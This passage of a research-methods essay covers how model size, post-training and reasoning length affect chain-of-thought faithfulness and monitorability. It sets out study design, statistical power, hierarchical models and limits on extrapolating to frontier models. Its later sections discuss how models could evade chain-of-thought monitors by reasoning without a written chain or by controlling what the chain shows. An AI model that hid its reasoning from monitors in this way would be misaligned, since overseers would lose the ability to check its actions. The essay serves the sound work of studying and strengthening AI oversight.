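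The 1.5-billion-parameter model's highest score was 39% when it trained only on following instructions and 57% when it trained on the other domains first and instructions afterwards. This 18-point difference from the choice of data is larger than the 13-point gap between the two models when both trained on all the data together. "Reinforcement-trained" is therefore too vague a label for a row in a crossed design, even when all the models come from one family.

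Training every size on identical data doesn't completely separate the effects of post-training from those of size. Xiong and colleagues sorted training problems by how often the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved them in 16 attempts. The model's average monitorability was 39% after training on the easy problems and 21% after training on the hard ones. A problem set that is easy for a large model may be hard for a small one, so identical training could leave the small model less monitorable. Researchers who run their own reinforcement learning should train one set of models on the same problems and another on problems chosen for each model so that solve rates are about equal across sizes.

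The gains in monitorability came with a narrower range of responses and more attention to the prompt, while attention from the answer to the reasoning tended to fall. Attention is only rough evidence of what a model uses, but this pattern suggests that reinforcement learning could make a hint's influence easier to detect without making the answer depend more on the chain of thought.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that monitorability falls when the reward doesn't match what the developer wants. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to make their chains of thought more informative about their outputs. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose chains had been degraded by earlier training, and it also improved monitorability in models without that damage. OpenAI's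 *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that size and reinforcement learning moved models' control over their own reasoning text in opposite directions.

### Why the studies disagree about post-training

The results conflict partly because the studies measure different things. A better model can rarely correct Xin's edits, but it can often recover from the flawed arguments that Han and colleagues insert, because those arguments concern ordinary questions. Reinforcement learning could therefore lower the score on Han's test and leave the score on Xin's unchanged. Xiong and colleagues measure whether a monitor can detect a hint's influence, which the other two tests don't measure.

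The treatments also differ. Xin's smaller models learned from larger ones, Han and colleagues compared separately released stages, and Xiong and colleagues continued training models that already reasoned at length. The order of training may also matter. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning after supervised learning made the chain more important to the answer. Han and colleagues found nearly the opposite, although the measures differ.

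The studies show that post-training can change faithfulness by 10 points or more at a fixed size. They don't establish that post-training generally matters more than size, because none of them tests several sizes under the same reinforcement learning. Such a test would be the most useful experiment to add.

### Ways to control reasoning length

A larger model may write a shorter chain because it needs fewer steps, or a longer one because its training rewarded long reasoning. Length can also directly affect faithfulness scores, because a longer chain has more room to mention a hint. A study that lets length vary measures the total effect of size, while one that holds length fixed leaves out any effect that works through it. Researchers can fix the token budget, the effort setting or the accuracy each model reaches.

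Prompting a model to use a fixed number of tokens doesn't reliably control the length of its reasoning. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used an average of 433 tokens when prompted to use 256 and 735 when prompted to use 1,024, and its accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed. The model seemed to write about as much as the problem required.

Cutting the reasoning off guarantees its length but can damage it. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports an accuracy of 56% when a model's thinking was stopped after 256 tokens and another 256 were reserved for the answer, compared with 87% for direct answers with thinking switched off and a limit of 256 tokens. If larger models finish within a limit that interrupts smaller ones, the cutoff will create a difference between sizes.

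Training models to write less can also change them in other ways. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) used three methods to shorten the chains of Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo 3 7B. One cut off responses at a fixed limit during training, another rewarded the model for meeting a length given in the prompt, and the third rewarded responses that were shorter than others to the same problem. They then used Mayne and colleagues' measure of how much a chain helps other models predict the answers to similar questions.

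The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. In Olmo, one method shortened the chain by about 70% and lowered the score from 38% to about 21%. Another method shortened Qwen3-8B's chain by 65% but raised its score from 30% to 33%. Changes in score correlated strongly with changes in how consistently a model answered the same question (0.87) and only weakly with changes in chain length (0.46).

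One task was to predict diabetes from patient records. The original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for nearly everyone else. After one form of length training, it answered yes in about half of its samples for patients with prediabetic levels, although it still named glucose as the main risk in its chains. Its score on this task fell from 77% to 12%.

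Monitorability mostly did not fall when the chains were shortened. Where it did, the loss depended more on the chain's length relative to the original model's than on the number of tokens left. This is also a problem for a fixed token budget, which shortens different models' chains by different proportions. A limit of 1,000 tokens removes half the chain of a model that would normally write 2,000, but nothing from one that would write 900.

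The way a researcher changes reasoning length can affect whether monitorability rises or falls. When Xiong and colleagues raised the maximum response length during reinforcement learning from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average monitorability fell from 36% to 29%. *Monitoring Monitorability* varied only how long already trained models reasoned, and found that longer chains were generally easier to monitor.

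### A small model that thinks for longer

*Monitoring Monitorability* also treats size and reasoning effort as separate variables. Guan and colleagues compared models of different pretraining scales at several effort settings, measuring both capability and monitorability. They found that a smaller model at high effort could match the capability of a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it needed more total computation to produce its answers.

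This doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model's chains are worse at a given level of effort, as these invented figures show:

| Effort setting | Small: accuracy | Small: monitorability | Large: accuracy | Large: monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Medium | 65% | 62% | 75% | 62% |
| High | 75% | 72% | 82% | 72% |

Size makes no difference to monitorability when both models use the same effort setting. When both have 65% accuracy, however, monitorability is 62% for the small model and 50% for the large one, because the large model reaches that accuracy with less reasoning. Both comparisons are correct, but the first shows the effect of size at a chosen setting, while the second helps in choosing a model for a job that requires a certain accuracy.

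Effort settings are also imperfect, because "medium" may not mean the same number of tokens, or the same share of a model's normal reasoning, at every size. A study should test several settings and report the tokens used at each, so that readers can compare models by either measure.

Guan and colleagues also concluded in December 2025 that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability. OpenAI has since reported a drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, so the result may not hold for newer models.

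### What to hold fixed

The right control depends on the question:

| Question | Hold fixed | Let vary |
|---|---|---|
| Will a larger model be harder to monitor in ordinary use? | Tasks and default settings | Chain length and accuracy |
| Which model is easier to monitor at a required level of performance? | Tasks and accuracy reached | Effort and cost |
| Does size change how a model uses its chain? | Training stage, difficulty for each model, number of written steps | Size |
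| Does post-training change how a model uses its chain? | Size, prompt, difficulty for each model, number of written steps | Training stage |

For the last two questions, tasks with a required format are safest. In the box-swap task, every model writes one line per swap, so the number of steps is the same without a token limit. On ordinary questions, researchers can let each model reason freely and then compare chains of similar length within groups of equally difficult questions. This is less reliable, because a long chain may be a sign of confusion in one model and the usual style of another.

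Thinking mode should count as a separate condition. If a post-trained model such as Qwen3-8B can run with thinking on or off, a study should test both settings and compare the base model to the post-trained model with thinking off. Comparing the base model to the post-trained model with thinking on would mix the effect of post-training with that of much longer reasoning. Researchers should also check that each run contains a chain of thought, since an empty thinking section can lower a score for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

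Sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At a temperature of 0, the model always chooses the most probable token, which makes runs easy to repeat. Xin, Han and colleagues, and Basu and Chakraborty all used this setting. However, a single run can't show whether an edit changed an answer the model strongly favored or one that was about as likely as the alternative.

The main experiment should use the same nonzero temperature for every model and run each question several times both with and without the intervention. Some models' answers will still vary more than others', because reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's range of responses. Researchers should report how often each model gives the same answer to a repeated question, and compare the change caused by the intervention with the change between runs without it. Repeating part of the experiment at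 a temperature of 0 would show whether the size trend depends on the sampling.

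## How many model sizes are needed to tell a trend from noise?

Running each question several times makes one model's score more precise, but it doesn't show how much another model of the same size would have differed. A study of size trends therefore needs enough models as well as enough questions. Five sizes from one family are about the minimum for detecting a large trend, and detecting a modest one takes eight or more.

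### Why the model is the unit of analysis

Suppose a model discloses a hint in 30% of 1,000 cases. The standard error, which is how far this rate typically falls from the rate over an unlimited supply of similar questions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{1000}}\approx 1.4\text{ percentage points}$$

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set, which suits comparing two particular models. In one of his examples, 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time.

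A claim about how faithfulness changes with size covers models that nobody tested, so the tested models are a sample, just as the questions are. Two models of the same size can differ in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, their depth or their learning rate. Because of these differences, scores will scatter around any trend line, however many questions each model answers.

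Xin's results on the letter puzzle show how large this scatter can be. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same number of non-embedding parameters (6.95 and 6.98 billion), but they followed the edit in 94% and 73% of runs. Xin calculated 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the problems and recalculating the rate. The intervals extend only 1 to 2 points either side of each rate. They are reasonable for these two models on this puzzle, but far too narrow to predict the rate for another model of that size. Some of the 22-point gap comes from differences in training between the families, so the scatter within one family should be smaller.

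Asking each model more questions does little to reduce the scatter around the trend line. Suppose each model answers 1,000 questions and the scores typically miss the line by 5 points. Question sampling alone would produce a scatter of 1.4 points. Because variances add, differences between models would produce a scatter of $\sqrt{5^2-1.4^2}\approx4.8$ points. Raising the number of questions to 10,000 would only reduce the total scatter from 5 points to 4.8.

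The number of questions matters more when few of them can be used, for example because hints rarely change a model's answers. Sampling error could then easily exceed the scatter between models. Related questions also provide less information than the same number of independent ones. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after he accounted for the grouping. A study that asks each question with six different hints should likewise treat the six responses as a group.

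Repeated sampling reduces noise to a limited extent. In Miller's example with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, taking ten answers to each question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question.

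### How large a slope a study can detect

The simplest analysis gives each model one score and fits a straight line to the scores against the logarithm of size. The standard error of the slope $b$ is

$$SE(b)=\frac{s}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the base-10 logarithm of model $i$'s size, $\bar{x}$ is the average of those logarithms, and $s$ is the residual scatter, or how far scores typically fall from the line. The slope $b$ is the change in points for each tenfold increase in size. It is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds $t\times SE(b)$, where $t$ depends on the number of models minus two, because fitting the line requires estimating both a slope and an intercept.

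For models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the base-10 logarithms of size in billions are 0.845, 1.114 and 1.845. The table compares these three sizes with eight sizes spaced evenly on a log scale over 2.5 orders of magnitude, such as from 100 million to 32 billion parameters. The scatter is 5 points in both cases.

| Step | 7B, 13B and 70B | Eight sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared distances from the average | 0.536 | 5.357 |
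| Square root of that sum | 0.732 | 2.315 |
| Standard error of the slope | 6.83 | 2.16 |
| Models minus two | 1 | 6 |
| Value of $t$ | 12.71 | 2.45 |
| Smallest significant slope, per tenfold increase | 87 points | 5.3 points |

Since 70 billion is ten times 7 billion, a slope of 87 points would raise a score from, say, 5% to 92% between the smallest and largest models. The three-model study needs such a steep slope partly because its sizes are close together, but mostly because three points give a very poor estimate of the scatter. If researchers already knew that the scatter was 5 points, the critical value would fall from 12.71 to 1.96 and a slope of 13 points would be enough.

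Keeping the range at 2.5 factors of ten shows what each extra size adds:

| Number of sizes | Smallest significant slope |
|---|---|
| 3 | 36 points |
| 4 | 11.5 points |
| 5 | 8.1 points |
| 6 | 6.6 points |
| 8 | 5.3 points |
| 12 | 4.1 points |

The range of sizes also matters. The five Qwen3 base models that Xin tested span only about 1.5 factors of ten, so with the same scatter, the slope would have to be about 14 points to be distinguishable from noise.

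These thresholds apply to the observed slope. If the true slope were exactly 5.3 points, the eight-model study would detect it only about half the time, because the observed slope would often be lower. An 80% chance of detection requires a true slope of a little over 7 points.

The calculation assumes that the trend is straight, that the models' errors are independent and roughly normal, and that the scatter is the same at every size. The thresholds are proportional to the scatter, and the assumed 5 points may be too low. Xin fitted an S-shaped curve to the ten Qwen3 models, and the reported fit implies that scores typically differ from the curve by about 11 points. This is largely because the base and post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter models differ by 47 points.

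A cruder test uses only the order of the scores, which avoids most of these assumptions. If size made no difference, every order would be equally likely. Three scores would then rise or fall steadily with size 33% of the time, four scores 8% of the time and five scores 1.7% of the time. With fewer than five sizes, even a perfectly ordered result can't be significant at the 5% level on this test.

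### What this means for published trends

The three Llama 2 models in the 2024 replication had same-answer rates of 59%, 60% and 65%. These rates lie within half a point of a straight line, but the slope of 6 points per tenfold increase in model size has a 95% interval from about −2 to 15. The interval is approximate because the rates are rounded, but it clearly includes zero, so these three models can't rule out a flat trend.

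Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became more informative with each increase in model size across six Qwen3 models. Chance alone would produce this ordering about once in 720 tries. The trend is therefore unlikely to be noise, although distillation could still have caused it.

The relationship between model size and disclosure in *Lie to Me* is too weak to be statistically significant. Its R² is 0.07, and with 12 models it would have to exceed about 0.33, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58. But a study of 12 models would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about 40% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 29 independent models.

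A line fitted to the published rates of the 11 models of known size rises 8 points for each tenfold increase in active parameters (95% interval −13 to 29). The data are therefore compatible with a moderate fall, no trend or a large rise.

Counting models can also overstate the evidence if some are closely related. Xin reports a correlation of 0.80 between size and the follows-edit rate among 12 capable models, with a p-value of 0.002. Eight of those models are the base and post-trained versions of four Qwen3 sizes, so the 12 models come from at most eight pretraining runs. With eight independent models, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.02, which is still significant but weaker evidence.

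The same caution applies to the R² of 0.74 that Bentham and colleagues found between accuracy and normalised unfaithfulness. Each point in that analysis is one model on one benchmark, so their 15 models could supply up to 120 points, but eight points from one model are not equivalent to one point from each of eight models.

### What a V-shape needs beyond a slope

To establish a V-shape, a study has to show that the score falls with model size up to some point and rises after it. A straight-line fit can miss this pattern, because a symmetrical V has an overall slope of zero.

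Noise also produces V-shapes easily. If scores are unrelated to model size, the middle of three models scores lowest a third of the time. With eight models, the lowest score falls somewhere between the two end sizes 75% of the time. Bentham and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on addition, so only the middle one, with 13 billion parameters, could have formed the bottom of a V. It had the lowest same-answer rate for both two-digit and three-digit sums, which they acknowledge might reflect how few sizes they had.

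One common approach adds a squared term to the line:

$$y=b_0+b_1x+b_2x^2+\varepsilon$$

A positive $b_2$ means that the curve bends upwards, but a score that falls steeply and then levels off can also produce one. Showing that the score falls and then rises also requires the curve's lowest point, at $x=-b_1/(2b_2)$, to lie well inside the range of sizes the study tested, after allowing for uncertainty in its position.

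A more direct test fits one line to the sizes below the turning point and another to those above it. The first slope must be significantly negative and the second significantly positive. With the eight sizes from the earlier example, four on each side, each slope has a standard error of 6.3 points and the critical value is 2.78. Both slopes must therefore be steeper than about 17 points per tenfold increase in size, more than three times the slope needed to detect a single straight trend.

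Researchers shouldn't put the turning point at the lowest observed score just because it is the lowest, since any bad luck that lowered that score would also make both sides of the V look steeper. They can take the turning point from an earlier study, or search for the best-fitting one and then run the same search on thousands of simulated datasets that contain no V. If the search often finds an equally steep V in the simulated data, the observed V is weak evidence of a real one.

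If Lanham and colleagues' explanation for the V is right, and models start to rely less on the chain once they can do a task without it, the V should turn at a larger model size on harder tasks. A study could test this by giving the same models tasks of several difficulties. Finding that shift would be better evidence for the explanation than finding a V on one task, because there is no reason to expect random dips to shift with difficulty.

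### A model that includes both questions and models

Averaging each model's responses into one score is simple, but it discards information about how many questions each model answered and which ones. A hierarchical model keeps every response while still treating the models as a sample. For model $m$'s response to question $i$, it estimates the probability $p_{im}$ of a faithful result:

$$\log\frac{p_{im}}{1-p_{im}}=\alpha_{f(m)}+\beta x_m+u_m+q_i$$

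$$u_m\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma_u^2),\qquad q_i\sim\text{Normal}(0,\sigma_q^2)$$

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\alpha_{f(m)}$ | Starting level of the family that model $m$ belongs to |
| $\beta$ | Slope, with $x_m$ the base-10 logarithm of size |
| $u_m$ | How far model $m$ departs from its family's trend |
| $q_i$ | How much question $i$ raises or lowers the score for every model |

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. If $\beta$ is 1, each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the odds by 2.7, so a score of 30% would rise to 54% after one such increase.

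The family term prevents a difference between developers from looking like an effect of size. The question term accounts for every model answering the same questions. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a comparison needs a term for each question, because using only a term for each group of questions misses most of the benefit of asking every model the same ones. The paper gives each model its own fixed average, which is suitable for deciding which of several models scores higher. Estimating a size trend requires treating models as varying randomly around a line, so that the uncertainty about $\beta$ depends on the number of models.

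Leaving out the model-level term $u_m$ would treat every response as separate evidence about size. With eight models and 1,000 questions each, question sampling alone gives the slope a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the scatter between models is 5 points, the correct standard error is 2.2, so a 95% interval calculated without $u_m$ would be less than a quarter of its proper width.

Bootstrapping over questions keeps the same models in every resample, so the resulting confidence interval doesn't account for differences between models. Bootstrapping over models solves this in principle but works poorly when there are few of them. With eight models, about a third of the resamples would leave out the largest one.

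*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignored grouping in the data gave biased estimates, which could make models look significantly different when they weren't. A bootstrap that resampled whole groups accounted for the grouping, but its estimates varied substantially with the amount of data. Hierarchical Bayesian models were more stable. The paper used software from *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which was developed at the UK AI Security Institute for evaluation data.

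Bayesian models combine the data with prior distributions, which describe plausible values before the results are seen. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026), a study of how language models transfer grammatical patterns between languages, fitted such a model to 72 separately trained runs, with one term for each test item and one for each run. Its prior for the spread between runs was centred on zero and made values far above 0.5 unlikely. Near a score of 50%, 0.5 on the log-odds scale is about 12 percentage points, and the 5-point scatter in the earlier examples is about 0.2.

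The choice of prior would matter more in a study of eight models, because so few models provide little information about $\sigma_u$. Researchers should report the slope under several priors and compare it with the slope of a simple line fitted to one score per model. If the two methods disagree strongly, the result probably depends on the prior.

The model above assumes that all families share one slope. Allowing each family its own slope is more realistic, but estimating how much slopes vary takes more than two or three families. A study of two families should report each slope separately. If it includes both base and post-trained versions of a model, it should also add a term for each pretraining run so that the two versions don't count as independent models.

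### What repeated training runs add

The most direct way to measure scatter is to train the same model several times with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) did this by adding nine training runs to the original one at each of five Pythia sizes between 14 and 410 million parameters.

Average accuracy was mostly consistent across the ten runs at each size. Individual answers were much less consistent, with agreement of about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On four-option questions, this means two runs give the same answer about 62% of the time if the models choose each letter equally often.

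Many faithfulness tests depend on how individual answers change, and two runs with equal accuracy could change different answers after a hint or an edit. Their overall faithfulness scores might still be similar, but stable accuracy is not enough to show that.

Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with spikes in training loss and unusually low accuracy. A researcher who trained each size once would have had a one-in-five chance of getting such a run at the largest size, and could have mistaken its low accuracy for the start of a decline.

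In the three-size example, three runs each at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters would lower the smallest significant slope from 87 points to about 9, assuming that all the scatter comes from the random seeds and that the trend is straight. Repeated runs can't reveal errors that every run at one size shares, such as an unsuitable learning rate or an unusual depth, or reduce their influence, but adding more sizes does reduce it.

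Few researchers could afford to pretrain a 70-billion-parameter model three times. Van der Wal and colleagues had to stop at 410 million parameters because of the cost. Researchers could repeat just the post-training stage instead, but this measures only the variation that post-training introduces.

An average over seeds can also be misleading. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained on tasks such as addition fell into two clusters, even when the researchers used a continuous score. Suppose every run scores either 20% or 80%, and a larger size only raises the chance of getting the higher score from 30% to 70%. The average would rise from 38% to 62%, but a study with one run at each size could find a 60-point rise, a 60-point fall or no change. Researchers should therefore plot the individual runs as well as their averages.

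### Curves that come from the measure

A sharp bend in a size trend may come from how researchers score responses. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) showed this for tasks that large models seemed to master suddenly. If a model gets each of $L$ tokens right with independent probability $p$, and a response counts as correct only when every token is right, accuracy is $p^L$. A gradual improvement in $p$ can then look like a sudden jump in accuracy.

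The follows-edit rate has this property because the model must carry out every remaining swap correctly. These invented figures assume twelve swaps after the edit:

| Accuracy on each swap | Follows the edit to the answer |
|---|---|
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |
| 99% | 89% |

The rate rises by 82 points, while accuracy on each swap rises by only 19. Some of the steep rise in the box-swap study could therefore come from the scoring. Researchers can check this by also measuring how often the next step follows from the edited one, because that measure doesn't multiply errors over the rest of the chain.

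Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two measures. One required an exact match with the target text, and the other gave credit only when the correct option was the most probable. On arithmetic, sudden jumps in GPT-3 models' scores became gradual improvements when the researchers counted how many digits were wrong. When they tested on more problems, they also found that small models that had seemed unable to do the task scored above chance.

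Some jumps in performance remain when a continuous score replaces an all-or-nothing one. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gave two exams to models at different points in training and found a tipping point under accuracy and under two continuous scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the rule Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, because it would miss the one in scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. A faithfulness study should report both an all-or-nothing score and a continuous one for the same responses, since a bend that appears in both is less likely to come from the scoring.

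When the smallest models can't do a task, or the largest score nearly 100%, the curve flattens whether or not the underlying behaviour has stopped changing. Scatter also shrinks near these limits, which violates the assumption of equal scatter and can make a study look more precise than it is. Using the log-odds scale can't recover differences the test didn't detect. Researchers should therefore use a pilot to find tasks on which most sizes score between about 20% and 80%. For tests with a known guessing rate, the lower end of the fitted curve should level off at that rate rather than at zero.

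### Fixing the analysis in advance

A study with five measures of faithfulness, two model families and two training stages has 20 slopes to test. If size had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. Dividing that level by 20 keeps the chance below 5%, but it raises the smallest significant slope in the eight-size example from 5.3 to 10.8 points.

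It is better to choose one main test for reliance and one for disclosure before collecting data, and to label the rest as exploratory. Researchers also don't need to compare every pair of models (28 pairs for eight models), because a size trend requires only one slope. For pairwise comparisons, Tukey's correction, a standard adjustment for testing every pair, is only approximate in statistical models with question effects, according to *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*.

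Analysis choices can also change the result, even when they don't look like extra tests. For the models in *Lie to Me*, size predicts disclosure much better when measured in total rather than active parameters, and there were two sets of disclosure rates to choose from. Someone who tried all four combinations and reported the best would have four chances to mistake noise for a trend. The paper states that its author did not preregister the study, meaning he didn't publish the analysis plan before seeing the results.

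Xin fixed the 50% step-accuracy threshold for capable models before looking at the results for large models. Two models barely passed, at 53% and 54%. A 60% threshold would have excluded both and lowered the correlation between size and the follows-edit rate from 0.80 to 0.71. The trend would remain, but the drop shows why researchers shouldn't choose such a threshold after seeing its effect.

A registered plan should have a public date and specify:

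- the main measure of reliance and of disclosure, including the judge's instructions
- the models, and whether size means total, active or non-embedding parameters
- the rules for unusable outputs, weak models and questions on which a hint had no effect
- the statistical model, its priors and the smallest slope that would matter in practice
- the test for a V-shape and how the researchers will choose its turning point

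Before running the experiment, researchers should try the whole analysis on simulated data, some with a trend and some without, to see how often it detects a real trend with the planned number of models and how often it reports a false one. This would also make clear what a null result means. If the smallest important slope is 5 points, a 95% interval from −2 to 2 rules out an important trend, while an interval from −13 to 29 rules out very little.

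Registration is less useful when the results are already public. Anyone can download the outputs of the box-swap and hint studies, so registering a plan to reanalyse them doesn't show that the researchers hadn't already seen the results. Researchers could instead develop the analysis on those outputs, register it, and then test it on a model family that neither study included.

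## Can a trend found in small open models be extended to frontier models?

A trend found in small open models can be extended only a short way, and mainly for tasks that frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time) still can't do without a chain of thought. The best-controlled comparisons of size stop at 14 or 32 billion parameters, so applying their results to a frontier model means extending a fitted curve into a range with no data. This assumes that the larger model has the same architecture and training recipe as the smaller ones, and that it still can't do the task without a chain of thought.

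A confidence interval doesn't test these assumptions. For a straight line fitted to $n$ models, the standard error of a prediction for a new model of log size $x_0$ is

$$SE_{\text{pred}}=s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}+\frac{(x_0-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_i(x_i-\bar{x})^2}}$$

With eight model sizes from 100 million to 32 billion parameters and a scatter $s$ of 5 points, the 95% interval extends about 13 points either side of the line in the middle of that range and about 19 points at 1 trillion parameters. The formula is valid only if the line continues, and the interval would be just as narrow if the trend reversed at 100 billion parameters.

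### What data at the ceiling can't show

A saturating curve rises and then levels off at a maximum. Here is one, along with a second curve that later falls, where $N$ is model size in billions of parameters:

$$A(N)=\frac{1}{1+N^{-2}}\qquad\qquad B(N)=\frac{A(N)}{1+(N/300)^2}$$

| Size | Curve A | Curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 26% | 26% |
| 1.7B | 74% | 74% |
| 4B | 94% | 94% |
| 8B | 98% | 98% |
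| 14B | 99% | 99% |
| 100B | 100% | 90% |
| 300B | 100% | 50% |
| 1,000B | 100% | 8% |

The curves are invented, but the first five sizes are those of the Qwen3 models in Xin's box-swap study, where the follows-edit rate also approached 100%. At 14 billion parameters the two curves differ by 0.2 points, far less than the usual scatter between models, so testing more models below that size wouldn't show which curve models follow.

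An easier task might show the fall in faithfulness in small models, because the fall would begin at a smaller size. Suppose models start solving two-step problems without a chain of thought at 10 billion parameters and three-step problems at 30 billion. If the pattern holds, they should start solving four-step problems at about 90 billion, and researchers could check this by testing one model of that size. This is still extrapolation, but they would find out early if the pattern failed.

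### Perplexity and no-CoT ability

The assumption that tasks stay beyond a model's no-CoT ability is probably the weakest of the three. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026). It examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect two proxies for monitorability: no-CoT capability and controllability. Controllability is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request, for example by reasoning through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome".

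OpenAI found that lower base-model perplexity and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought (CoT), while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase models' control over their CoT. It calls these two measures imperfect proxies but concludes that together they indicate that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. Inc. Russia, which covered the study, cautions that in some tests, models with more control over their CoT were no more successful at evading monitors. No-CoT capability is also an indirect measure, since a model that could skip the written steps may still write them.

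Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives each actual token $x_t$ a probability based on the tokens before it, the log-perplexity over $T$ tokens is

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and the perplexity is $e^{\ell}$. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced new mathematics. The first corresponds to being as uncertain as if 2.7 tokens were equally likely, and the last to 2.1. OpenAI measured these values on its own code, so they don't apply to text in general.

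Models that predict text better should plausibly also reason better without CoT, because pretraining rewards every improvement in the internal reasoning that prediction requires. For example, to predict what follows "264 + 964 =" in a text that shows no working, a model has to do the sum internally.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post from December, compiles further evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the no-CoT capabilities of the models that developers fine-tune from it. This evidence isn't fully independent of OpenAI's study, which the post cites as already showing the relationship. It also cites OpenAI's post on perplexity, which supplies only the perplexity side of the correlation because it doesn't include no-CoT results.

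Two quantities that both improve over time can also easily correlate across successive models, even if neither drives the other. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 may be a counterexample to the correlation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that they have similar perplexities on OpenAI's graph despite being almost three years apart. If no-CoT ability rose over those years, as the frontier trend suggests, perplexity can't fully explain the rise. However, thezvi mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for a change of tokenizer, which could hide some of the improvement in perplexity.

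Perplexity depends on data, architecture and training compute as well as parameter count. More efficient training could give a 14-billion-parameter model the no-CoT ability that a 32-billion-parameter model has today. A curve plotted against parameter count would then be out of date even for new models within the size range it covered.

### Two horizons growing at different rates

This can be consistent with the evidence that reliance rises with size on long serial tasks, if the longest task a model can do with a chain grows faster than the longest it can do without one.

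Researchers use time horizons to measure what models can do with and without a chain of thought. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the horizon for models working normally, with a chain of thought, doubles every few months. Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested models without one on 43 benchmarks in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They found a horizon of about three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5, which had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Earlier work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found a no-CoT horizon of 3.5 minutes on maths problems, doubling about every nine months. Both studies thus found slower growth without a chain of thought than METR found with one.

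The table starts from a no-CoT horizon of 3 minutes that doubles every 12 months, and an assumed horizon of 3 hours with a chain that doubles every 4 months:

| | Start | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon without a chain | 3 minutes | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Horizon with a chain | 3 hours | 24 hours | 1,536 hours |
| Ratio between them | 60 | 240 | 3,840 |
| Does a 10-minute task need a chain? | Yes | Yes | No |

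Reliance on the chain would eventually fall in a study that kept using the 10-minute task, but it would keep rising in one that always used the hardest tasks its models could do. The same reasoning applies to model size if, within a family, each increase in parameters extends the horizon with a chain by a larger factor than the horizon without one.

The two horizons aren't strictly comparable. METR's estimates come from a different set of tasks. Also, a question that takes a person three minutes may require several dependent steps, or only a fact that the person is slow to recall. A study of reliance should therefore count the dependent steps in each question as well as the minutes it takes a person.

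For monitoring, the no-CoT horizon matters more than the ratio. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggested that the risk of evading monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. If so, the risk will extend to tasks that need more reasoning as the no-CoT horizon grows. The horizon may also grow faster than it has so far. The UK AI Security Institute estimated Astra's no-CoT horizon on maths at around 30 minutes, well above the earlier trend, though it warned that the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

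### When the architecture or the recipe changes

An ordinary Transformer passes each token through its layers once. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can think for longer before they write each token of the chain of thought. draganover writes that Astra is reportedly a looped Transformer, which reuses its layers. A 60-layer model that runs through its layers twice does 120 layers of sequential computation with no extra parameters. Its position on a plot against parameter count would stay the same, although it could do more steps internally.

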